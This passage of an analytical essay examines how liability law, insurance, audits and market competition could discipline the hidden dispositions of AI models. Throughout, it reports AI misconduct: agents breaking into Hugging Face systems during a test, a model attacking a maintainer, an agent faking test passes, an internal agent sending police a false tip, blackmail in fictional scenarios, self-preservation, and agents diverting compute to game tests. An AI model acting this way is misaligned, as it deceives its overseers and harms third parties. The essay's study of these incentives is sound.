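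Harm during testing is another gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which the directive defines as first use in the Union in the course of business. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal security evaluation with reduced safeguards. A European injured by a model that escaped from such a test in California before its launch might have no claim under the directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have made responsibility for harm during testing part of the European debate.

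In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled some of these gaps. It would have made it easier for people and companies to sue over careless use of AI, including for kinds of loss that product liability leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. The Act mostly sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them, and although fines can deter, they do not compensate the firm that lost its records.

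### Proof in American courts

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI systems in general, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on ordinary lawsuits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Legal experts doubt that existing law makes creators liable in this way. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

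Most victims would have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care in testing, releasing or monitoring the model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose stricter liability under current law if they think AI is socially useful. Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove, especially while norms for AI safety are still forming. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that a court need not understand a system to find fault with it, and that a driverless car running a red light, for example, may be enough.

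Lior's argument works for conduct that is wrong on its face, such as running a red light or attacking a stranger's software project. Many bad dispositions lead to conduct that is not obviously wrong in a single case. When an agent gives a poor recommendation, a court has to decide whether the cause was a tendency of the model, an unlucky guess or a badly written question.

Most of the cases now in court concern conversations with chatbots. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined 13 suits alleging that ChatGPT caused serious mental harm and, in some cases, suicide. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) include the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. His family argues that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer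 would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes relatives who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

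Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October, and that private plaintiffs filed five complaints in the same week.

These suits test the law under conditions fairly favourable to plaintiffs. The families noticed the harm, they know which product was involved, and a written record of the conversations often survives. They still have to prove that the model was defective and that it caused the death. A company that lost a contract because an agent quietly falsified a report would start with much less information.

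Congress is considering stricter rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so what counts as reasonable would still be in dispute. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

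### Whether the developer can pay

The chatbot company Character.ai settled five suits over harm to teenagers early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, although investors had valued it at $1 billion three years earlier. Anyone with an unsettled claim now has to share those assets with other creditors. The company lists more than 200 creditors, and the filings reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) do not address how the court will treat the lawsuits.

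Liability was probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, had spent $56.1 million on computing since January, and had never earned enough from subscriptions to cover these costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A firm already close to bankruptcy has little to fear from a lawsuit, because it can lose little more than it is already about to lose.

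Richer developers can also run out of money if the harm is large enough. In general,

expected payment = chance that the claim succeeds × the smaller of the harm and what the developer can pay

Suppose a developer can pay $20 billion, and victims have a one-in-four chance of proving their case.

| Harm | Most the developer could pay | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
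| $20 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $5 billion | 0.5% |

Harm above $20 billion costs the developer nothing extra. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster, safety work that halved this chance would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the developer only $25 million a year. A developer that cared only about money would not do the work if it cost $30 million.

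For small harms, courts can correct for the low chance of proof by raising the penalty. If victims win one case in four, ordering the developer to pay four times the harm restores the full incentive. For the $100 billion disaster, the penalty would be $400 billion, 20 times what the developer has.

Contracts further limit what developers must pay. OpenAI's American terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability to a customer at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription could recover up to $240. Banks have begun to use similar terms, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by their own AI agents. The European directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim under it. Caps also do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as the maintainer whom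 Mythos 5 attacked. They matter most for business buyers, whom the European directive does not cover.

Insurers could pay when a developer cannot, but some want the option not to cover AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some liability policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so a single flaw could bring claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, which might bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay any one of them.

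In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling insurance developed by Armilla, a Canadian start-up, for firms whose AI tools perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. This suits a chatbot whose error rate rises from 5% to 15%, but it offers little protection against a bad disposition that the assessment missed, because the model has not become any worse.

### Proof of what was delivered

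Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something and, if the driver can read the wear on it, whether the repair was necessary. An AI buyer would like similar proof of which model answered, what the developer did to make it safe, and how it tends to behave.

| What the buyer wants proved | Available in late 2026? | Main obstacle |
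|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Partly, mostly for models with public weights | No trusted copy of a closed model |
| What safety work the developer did | Beginning, through outside assessors | Access, scope and redaction |
| The disposition itself | Bad ones sometimes, good ones no | Untested conditions, evaluation awareness |

Audits that identify which model answered a query already work tolerably well against resellers of known models, but not against a developer that quietly changes its own model. Secure chips could help, because they can sign a record of which program they ran. If the developer had published a digital fingerprint of the model in advance, a buyer could check that today's model is the same file as last month's, but would learn nothing more about how it behaves.

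Proof of safety work has improved most in the past three months. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would do comparable work. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

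People inside the company can see things that no buyer could, such as whether staff finished a planned round of tests or found a fault two days before a launch. This helps when a developer keeps a worrying finding to itself. But a company can agree a scope that leaves out the awkward question, and six people cannot check most of what a large laboratory does. They can check whether and how Anthropic searched its transcripts for security incidents, but they could not repeat the search.

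*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline set by the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary. Auditors hired by the companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with them, as financial auditors do, and so far nobody outside the companies has said what happens to a company that gets a bad report.

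Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that many countries guard against this kind of conflict by separating doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug earns nothing from selling it. An assessor who sells no AI and loses nothing when a launch is delayed is in the same position as those doctors. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them but also makes buyers depend heavily on a single organisation.

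Even a perfect audit would provide only verifiability, and the theory also requires equal markups. A developer sells a model at one price, whatever it spent on safety, so every dollar it spends on safety reduces its profit. Proof of that spending helps only if buyers will pay more for a safer model.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, users pay for reliability only to the extent that they understand the evidence for it. In the earlier example, reliability is worth $10 to a user and the delay that comes with it costs $3. More than 30% of users must then understand the audit for the reliable service to have a higher market value than its faster rival. If the reliable service also costs $2 more to run, that share must exceed 50%. Zhang and colleagues assume that the cost of certification grows with the square of its intensity, so raising the share by 30 percentage points costs nine times as much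 as raising it by ten. A 200-page report by an excellent assessor may raise the share very little.

The disposition itself is the hardest of the three to prove. No number of clean transcripts can prove that a disposition is good, so assessors can honestly certify only that a competent person looked in certain places and found no problems.

### The laboratory result and the largest harms

In the 2011 laboratory markets, liability raised efficiency from 18% to 84%, while it was 16% with verifiability. Under liability, the computer did not let the students who played the sellers leave a serious problem unsolved, so all four links held every time. The experiment shows what happens when liability works, but it provides little evidence about a legal system in which one claim in four succeeds. It is therefore not a good reason for governments to concentrate on liability and neglect auditors.

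Critics of relying on lawsuits argue that AI liability is weakest where the harm is largest. The table compares three kinds of failure.

| | Small hidden loss, such as faulty code | Injury to a user | Disaster across many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed? | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Traced to the model? | Rarely | Yes, if the conversation survives | Probably, after a long investigation |
| Provable? | Seldom worth a lawsuit | Disputed in the US, easier in the EU | Disputed, and EU law leaves out most business losses |
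| Payable? | Yes | Yes, unless the firm is bankrupt | A small part |

The critics are right about payment, and the European rules on business losses make the problem worse. But they are wrong about notice, because a disaster is the harm most certain to be noticed, and investigators would probably trace it to the model. Small hidden losses probably escape liability almost completely, and they may add up to a large sum because a billion people use these models. Liability is closest to the version tested in the laboratory when the injured people can be identified, and most of the lawsuits concern such injuries.

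The incentive to prevent a disaster has to come mainly before it happens. If a developer causes $1 trillion in harm, a court can take everything it owns, but the developer will have weighed that loss against the cost of safety work years earlier, and discounted it for the chance that nothing would happen.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must pay for any injury it causes, even if the owner took precautions. American law already applies the rule to unusually dangerous activities, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that it should apply to the most advanced AI. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to developers of general models trained with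 more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only for catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

Strict liability suits hidden dispositions because it gives developers a reason to look for them before they cause harm. Under negligence, a developer that never ran a test can defend itself by pointing out that nobody else in the industry ran it, but under strict liability it pays for the harm anyway and so gains nothing by staying ignorant.

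But the rule neither helps anyone notice a failure nor gives the developer more money to pay claims. If it doubled the chance of a successful claim in the $100 billion example, the expected payment would rise from 5% to 10% of the harm. If every claim succeeded, the payment would be 20%. Kahn also reports fears that the rule would hold back open-source developers, who give their models away and cannot control how others use them, and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for harm caused by its customers' products may prefer to make those products itself.

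Negligence can also give developers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability if courts can tell who did. As in the earlier example of hidden safety work, a developer saves more by taking care if it pays only for careless failures than if it pays for all of them. Embedded assessors would make negligence more workable because their reports are evidence of what the developer did. Verifiability can therefore strengthen liability, although the theory treats each as sufficient alone.

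*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes getting around the limit on payment by having courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Suppose a certain kind of attack does minor harm 999 times for every time it causes the $100 billion disaster, and the developer could never pay $80 billion of that disaster. It could instead pay about $80 million extra in each minor case, which adds up to the same amount. A court would have to estimate how close each case came to disaster, which depends on the model's disposition, and replays like AISI's could help with that estimate. The proposal also depends on better reporting, because victims most often fail to notice small cases.

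### Compulsory insurance

Governments could make developers insure the harm they cannot pay for, as they do with car drivers. If the developer in the example had to buy $80 billion of cover, victims with a one-in-four chance of proof could expect 25% of their losses instead of 5%. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, a fair premium would be

1% × 1/4 × $80 billion = $200 million a year

If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that had halved the risk, the safety work would save the developer $100 million in premiums and $25 million in its own expected payments. This $125 million incentive would be five times as large as before, but only a quarter of the harm prevented.

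This depends on the insurer recognising the safer developer. An insurer that cannot tell developers apart charges them all the same premium, and the saving falls back to $25 million. Insurers then face the same problem as other buyers of a credence good, although they can demand access that a customer with a $20 subscription cannot. They might insist on an embedded assessor, or refuse to cover a model that fails AISI's simulations. It is uncertain whether any group of insurers would offer $80 billion of cover for such a risk. Without a government guarantee for the largest losses, compulsory insurance might amount to a ban.

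### Payment based on the buyer's report

Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, ask whether a contract can rest on the buyer's word when only the buyer knows whether a service worked. In their model, an expert can put effort into a diagnosis that imperfectly indicates whether a cheap treatment will be enough. Nobody else sees the effort or the result. If the cheap treatment fails, only the buyer knows, and the expensive treatment follows later.

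Buyers may falsely claim that a treatment failed to get their money back. A contract can discourage this by making a buyer who reports a failure pay for the expensive treatment, which is worthless to someone whose problem is already solved. Bester and Dahm prove that a suitable contract always leads to the best possible outcome if buyers lose nothing by waiting. The more they lose by waiting, the fewer the cases in which it does. The best outcome is also always possible if different experts diagnose and treat the problem.

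Some AI services fit this arrangement. A customer could pay little for an answer from a cheap model, report that it did not solve the problem, and then pay for a stronger one. This would reduce undertreatment on tasks where the customer can tell that something is wrong, and would give the provider a reason to choose the right model the first time.

It does not extend to hidden dispositions. If an agent rewrote correct code to satisfy a faulty test, its user would report that all was well, because the agent had said so and the tests passed. Delay also matters more when a failure does damage than when it only leaves a problem unsolved, since a stronger model cannot undo the publication of stolen records. Bester and Dahm's other result may be more useful here. A firm could ask one model to do the work and a model from a different developer to check it, so that the checker had no stake in the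 first model's record. The two might still share a blind spot, particularly if their developers trained them in similar ways.

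## Which market equilibria the theory predicts for AI

Courts and auditors only partly protect AI buyers, so neither of the conditions that in theory keep an expert market honest fully holds. The theory then allows several equilibria, outcomes that last because no buyer or seller gains by being the only one to change. A market can also be in different equilibria for different qualities of the same product. Competition may work well for a model's speed, which everyone can see, but badly for its honesty under pressure.

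### What each outcome would look like

In a breakdown, buyers expect the worst quality and pay accordingly, so careful developers lose money and leave, and sales shrink, as in Akerlof's used-car market. Firms would stop using AI for any work where mistakes are expensive. A breakdown can also be partial. A hospital might let a model write letters but not let it handle prescriptions, and sales figures would not show the purchases the hospital decided against.

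If the market pools on low hidden quality, sales may still be very large. Developers compete on the qualities buyers can observe, spend little on the hidden ones, and describe their models in similar, reassuring terms. Prices follow capability and speed. Occasionally an audit or accident uncovers a failure that buyers didn't know was common.

In a separating equilibrium, buyers can tell good models from bad ones and pay more for the good ones. A high price can itself signal quality, but *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) explains that the price has to be high enough to deter imitators, and that fewer buyers trade at that price.

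Suppose a developer has one model and only the developer knows whether it is sound. As in the earlier example, a sound model costs $8 a month per customer to supply and an unsound one $4. Each of 100 customers values an unsound model at $5, and their values for a sound one are spread evenly from $8 to $16. If customers could see that the model was sound, the developer would charge $12 and 50 of them would buy. But the seller of an unsound model could copy that price and earn $400, compared with $100 at the honest price of $5. Copying stops being worthwhile only when the price reaches about $15.30, at which only about nine customers would buy.

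Even this works only because an unsound model costs less to supply, so its seller loses more profit with each customer who leaves. If both models cost the same to run, which is plausible once training is over, buyers can't use the price to tell them apart.

A warranty is another possible signal. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on expert services, notes that economists have long accepted that a promise to pay for failures can reveal hidden quality. Suppose an unsound model fails a customer badly in one month out of ten and a sound one in one month out of 100. A seller who passes off an unsound model as sound can charge each customer $12 a month instead of $5. A promise to pay $70 per failure cancels that $7 gain and costs the seller of a sound model only 70 cents a month. If customers notice only one failure in ten, the promise has to be $700. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so much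 larger than the customer's loss, under the penalty doctrine. And if every copy of the model fails in the same week, the seller would owe ten million customers $7 billion.

The remaining outcome is a market kept honest by liability. Unreliable models would disappear because their sellers would lose more on claims than they saved by selling them. Buyers would not have to understand test reports. Developers would probably pay promptly for failures, insurers would insist on inspections, and models would differ little in the behaviour that the law covers.

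### The quality trap

Zhang and colleagues show how a market can settle on low quality even when a better product is available and worth its cost. In their model, the hidden quality is reliability, such as a low rate of invented facts. Two providers compete, and users also care about things unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface.

The game has three steps. Each provider first decides whether to develop a reliable model, which is slower and costs more to build and run. A provider with a reliable model then decides how much to spend on truthful certification, such as an outside audit, which only some users understand. Finally, both providers set their prices.

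The paper gives no numerical example, but its formulas are enough to build one. Suppose reliability is worth $4 a month to a user, the delay costs the user 50 cents, and the reliable model costs 50 cents more per user to run. Half the users understand the evidence before any certification. Raising that share by 12.5 percentage points costs 12.5 cents per user in the market, and doubling the increase quadruples the cost. A user with the strongest preference for one interface would lose $1 by switching to the other.

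If both providers offer the fast, unreliable model, each charges $1, serves half the users and earns 50 cents per user in the market. Now suppose one of them develops the reliable model. Its best policy is to certify until 62.5% of users understand the evidence. Users then see an average advantage of 0.625 × $4 − $0.50 = $2. The reliable provider charges $2, its rival cuts its price to 50 cents, and three-quarters of users choose the reliable model. The provider's profit is

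0.75 × ($2 − $0.50) − $0.125 = $1

before the cost of development. That is 50 cents more than it earned before, so it will develop the model only if doing so costs less than 50 cents per user.

Society gains much more than the provider. Each user of the reliable model is $3 better off after subtracting the delay and the running cost, whether or not they understood the audit. Three-quarters of users use that model, so the average gain across all users is $2.25. Subtracting the cost of certification and the inconvenience to people who preferred the other interface leaves about $2.06, compared with $2.07 under the best possible amount of certification.

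| Development cost per user | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $0.375 | Both providers reliable |
| $0.375 to $0.50 | One reliable, one fast and cheap |
| $0.50 to $2.07 | Both unreliable, although one reliable provider would be better for society |
| Above $2.07 | Both unreliable, and a reliable provider would not be worth its cost |

The third row is what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. In general, a trap exists when the development cost is below the value to society but so high that a single reliable provider is not rewarded and two reliable providers would cut quality. These providers choose their quality, unlike Akerlof's car owners, who start out with good or bad cars. The market pays the providers too little for choosing high quality.

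The trap is probably harder to escape for dispositions. If only one user in five understood the evidence at the start, and nothing else changed, neither provider would gain by offering the reliable model first, even if developing it were free. The calculation also counts only benefits to users, so it understates the trap for dispositions that mainly protect other people, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack.

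### Certification, standards and liability

Zhang and colleagues stress that the three usual remedies are not interchangeable. The example of a development cost of $1 per user, which is in the middle of the trap, shows why.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests and reports, so that 75% of users understand the evidence from the start | What users will pay for reliability | One provider develops the reliable model, since this now pays at any cost below $1.06 |
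| Ban on unreliable models | Which models providers may sell | Society gains $1 per user if both providers stay, but each loses 50 cents per user |
| Liability that costs an unreliable provider $1 more per user | What an unreliable model costs its provider | The same as better tests, although no user understands more |

The ban is the least secure of the three because Zhang and colleagues assume that both providers stay in business. In this example at least one would leave, and any survivor would face no competition. They favour minimum standards for uses such as medicine, where nearly everyone needs reliability, but not for casual drafting, where a fast, less reliable tool may be the sensible purchase.

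Liability works even when users are poorly informed. If the whole $4 benefit were avoided harm, victims would need to recover only about a quarter of their losses to produce the result in the table. That is encouraging for reliability, where failures are frequent and small enough for a developer to pay, but less so for a disposition that appears only once, in a disaster. Zhang and colleagues also warn that heavy liability can make models refuse too much, and they suggest reducing it for providers that pass an audit.

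*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate, who consults an AI tool. The developer can invest in improving the tool, but the doctor can't see how much it has invested. The tool gives the right answer when it works from sound information and is right half the time otherwise. Suppose 30% of such operations would harm the patient, and the tool recommends operating. The risk of harm is then 12.5% if the tool works from sound information half the time, and about 2% if it does so nine times in ten.

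In this model, the developer invests only because it might have to pay damages. But a doctor who can pass the blame to the developer has less reason to check the tool's advice. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the doctor should be liable only while human checking is essential, and that liability should shift to the developer once the tool is accurate enough without it. During this transition, a better tool can end checking too early, and doctors who become better at checking can lead the developer to invest less.

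### Prices and misaligned agents

So far the seller has chosen the hidden quality, but an AI agent working on its own also makes choices, and prices may restrain it too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Pinter (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, studies this case. Firms give computing power to an agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't enforce how it uses the computing power. Buyers of credence goods are worse off because they don't know what the agent wants either.

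The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. It diverts computing power until one more unit is worth the same to it in either use:

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the amount diverted, ψ is the weight the agent puts on its score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The share of income people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm, is m.

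Prices discourage agents from diverting computing power. If agents everywhere divert half of it, useful computing power becomes scarcer, which in Pinter's main example raises the profit from one more useful unit by 59% if wages stay the same. But firms with less useful AI also want fewer workers, so wages fall, which brings the total rise in profit per additional useful unit to 74%. An agent that cares about profit therefore has a stronger reason to return to useful work, even though the firm as a whole is poorer.

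Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that the more computing power agents divert, the more likely a disaster becomes, for example because an agent breaks into systems that other firms depend on. A disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the agent's score, so as the risk grows, useful work loses value to the agent while cheating does not.

The same technology and agents can then produce two very different equilibria. If everyone expects little diversion, profits look safe and useful work is attractive, so little diversion occurs. If everyone expects a great deal of diversion, profits look likely to be lost, and the agents might as well pursue their scores. The table uses Pinter's example, with the last three rows calculated from its formulas.

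| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Share of income people expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |

There is also a solution at 35%, but small errors in expectations would push the economy away from it. The figures are deliberately extreme, since a disaster in this example destroys 99% of output. They show that two equilibria are possible but don't indicate how likely the bad one is.

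To find more likely values, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, how much computing power agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how probable a disaster would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain afterward. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, with 1% to 7% of computing power diverted and a disaster probability of 0.1% to 1.3% a year. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion is "largely an input". The AI models' estimates of diversion without shared risk were already between 1% and 6.5%, and the economic model added at most 0.13 percentage points.

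This is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. One of the four assessors was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers to Ozer and Nti's questionnaire had poorly matched its own behavior. In two of the assessors' pessimistic scenarios, the probability of disaster is about 68% and 83%, and one combination of values within a single assessor's ranges again allows several equilibria. A measured rate of diversion in real firms would be better evidence than any number of such opinions.

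In Pinter's model, owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make cheating less rewarding. But when every firm does this, useful output grows and wages rise, which lowers the profit from useful work and undoes part of the gain. Moving a little money from computing power to checks still raises welfare, because it lowers the shared risk without reducing useful output. Putting many firms' agents under one controller, as happens when they all buy from the same developer, can increase or reduce diversion. A large controller takes more account of the disaster risk, but also of how diversion holds down the wages its clients pay.

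### What sales can and can't reveal

AI developers' sales rule out a general market breakdown. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for that quarter of 2026 was 12 times as much as a year earlier and more than in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts. Nothing in these figures suggests that suspicious buyers are leaving.

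Growth on this scale fits the other three outcomes about equally well. Erlei calculated what selfish sellers would do in the repair game if they could offer buyers no protection and gave up nothing by trading. Competition pushes the price down to 3 points, every customer visits a seller, and every car gets the cheap repair. Buyers and sellers together earn 12 points, compared with 24 if every repair is the right one. The number of customers is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the repairs are right.

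Differences between models are more informative than sales. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they did not know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The most accurate model listed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, guesses far more often. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate.

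| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partly answered or declined | 36 | 10 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those not correct | 11% | About 69% |

A user who never checks answers might well prefer the first model, and a user who always checks might prefer the second. Guessing is only loosely related to dishonesty, but the gap shows that leading developers have not all settled on the same level of a quality that ordinary users find hard to see. The market could still be in a pooling equilibrium, where good and bad models look alike to buyers however much they differ, so the test is whether the difference affects what buyers pay. Guessing is also no longer quite hidden, since anyone can now look up the rates.

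Developers advertise their models' dispositions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world. This is some evidence of demand for alignment, since the claim would be pointless if no customer cared about it. It is poor evidence of quality, because a developer with a badly aligned model could make the same claim. AISI's simulations, despite their limits, gave less favorable results.

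### Does hidden quality come with visible quality?

If good dispositions came with qualities that buyers can see, buyers would not need to see the dispositions themselves. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios designed to put pressure on them, covering 37 kinds of behaviour such as flattery, deception and sabotage. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Across the 19 models with a capability score, this factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability.

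If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that the more capable of two models is also the better behaved about three times in four. A buyer who knew nothing about dispositions would therefore still choose fairly well by picking the more capable model. The shared factor also helps testers, because a model's behaviour in the situations they tried may indicate how it would behave in situations they did not think of.

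Other studies are less encouraging. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found that GPT-5 scored best on factual accuracy, at 0.76, and worst on honesty, at 0.14. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 0.43 on honesty. Accuracy and honesty rose together slightly across all the models, but the exception was at the top, among the models most buyers choose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), more capable models did better on customer service tasks but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The link between capability and this harmful behavior weakened when the researchers added more models.

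Wang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust all such correlations, including the favourable one. Two of their safety tests seemed to conflict strongly across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, and they acknowledge that the pattern may arise because developers work on many behaviours at once, in which case it would last only as long as developers kept doing so. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not follow the general factor, and it is among those that matter most in rare, high-stakes situations.

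### Developers as their own customers

Developers rely heavily on their own models to write code and do research. When an agent fakes a test result inside the company that trained it, the company suffers the consequences. The company also has the full record of what the agent did and engineers who can read it, so a quality that outsiders must take on trust may be an experience quality for the developer.

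This can change the developer's decision in the earlier example, where hidden safety work cost $20 million and reduced the developer's expected losses by $15 million. If the work also saved the developer's own engineers $10 million of trouble, the developer would do it, and every outside customer would benefit without having to check anything.

A developer's use of its own model helps only with behaviour that hurts the developer. Its engineers are not harmed by a model that flatters lonely users or is willing to help strangers with cyberattacks. The developer may also use a different version of the model from the one it sells. Even a company that uses its model heavily can miss things. Anthropic apparently found out only months later that an internal agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

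### Honest sellers and rival biases

Some developers may take care even where nobody would notice, as many sellers did in the laboratory and field experiments. An honest developer can survive in a pooling equilibrium as long as the common price covers its costs, although it earns less than its rivals. Buyers in that equilibrium can't tell which developers are honest, so whether they get a good model is a matter of luck.

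Because there are only a few leading AI developers, one conscientious firm can serve a large part of the market, which no single honest garage could do in car repair. But buyers then depend on that firm staying honest. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and its future shareholders will see the cost of careful training more clearly than its benefits.

Competition might help even if no developer is well aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who chooses among several AI providers, each with its own interests. If the user's interests are close to some weighted mix of the providers' interests, the user does well in equilibrium. For example, a patient might consult one model whose provider earns commission from hospitals and another whose provider earns it from insurers. The paper's simulations also look at the worst equilibrium for the user, which is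 a demanding test.

Adding more providers does not cancel a bias they all share, such as a tendency to flatter, since every provider gains when users feel pleased. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may share other faults. Pinter mentions switching between competing models as a possible further restraint on agents, but leaves it to future work.

### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

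| Outcome | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Careful developers withdraw their models or cut back on training them | Growing use in work where mistakes are expensive |
| Pooling on low hidden quality | A bad published test leaves a model's price and sales unchanged | Customers leave after such a test |
| Premium tier | Buyers pay more for better-tested dispositions at equal capability and speed | The premium disappears once researchers allow for capability and speed |
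| Honest market under liability | Behaviour improves most where victims can sue | Behaviour improves equally everywhere, or nowhere |

Researchers could already look for some of these. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, so economists with sales data could check whether firms that give agents access to outside systems bought less of it afterwards than firms that use it only for writing. They would have to account for the new models that competitors released in the same months.

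Evidence from simpler goods suggests that published results can change a market. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which visible hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and led diners to choose those with better grades. Report cards for hospitals and doctors also influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to choose which patients to treat. An AI developer could similarly protect a published score by steering its model away from the tasks on which it would be graded.

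The new European liability law offers a test of the last row because it covers injuries to people but not a company's lost business records. If liability is what improves dispositions, models released in Europe should become more careful with patients' health sooner than with companies' databases.
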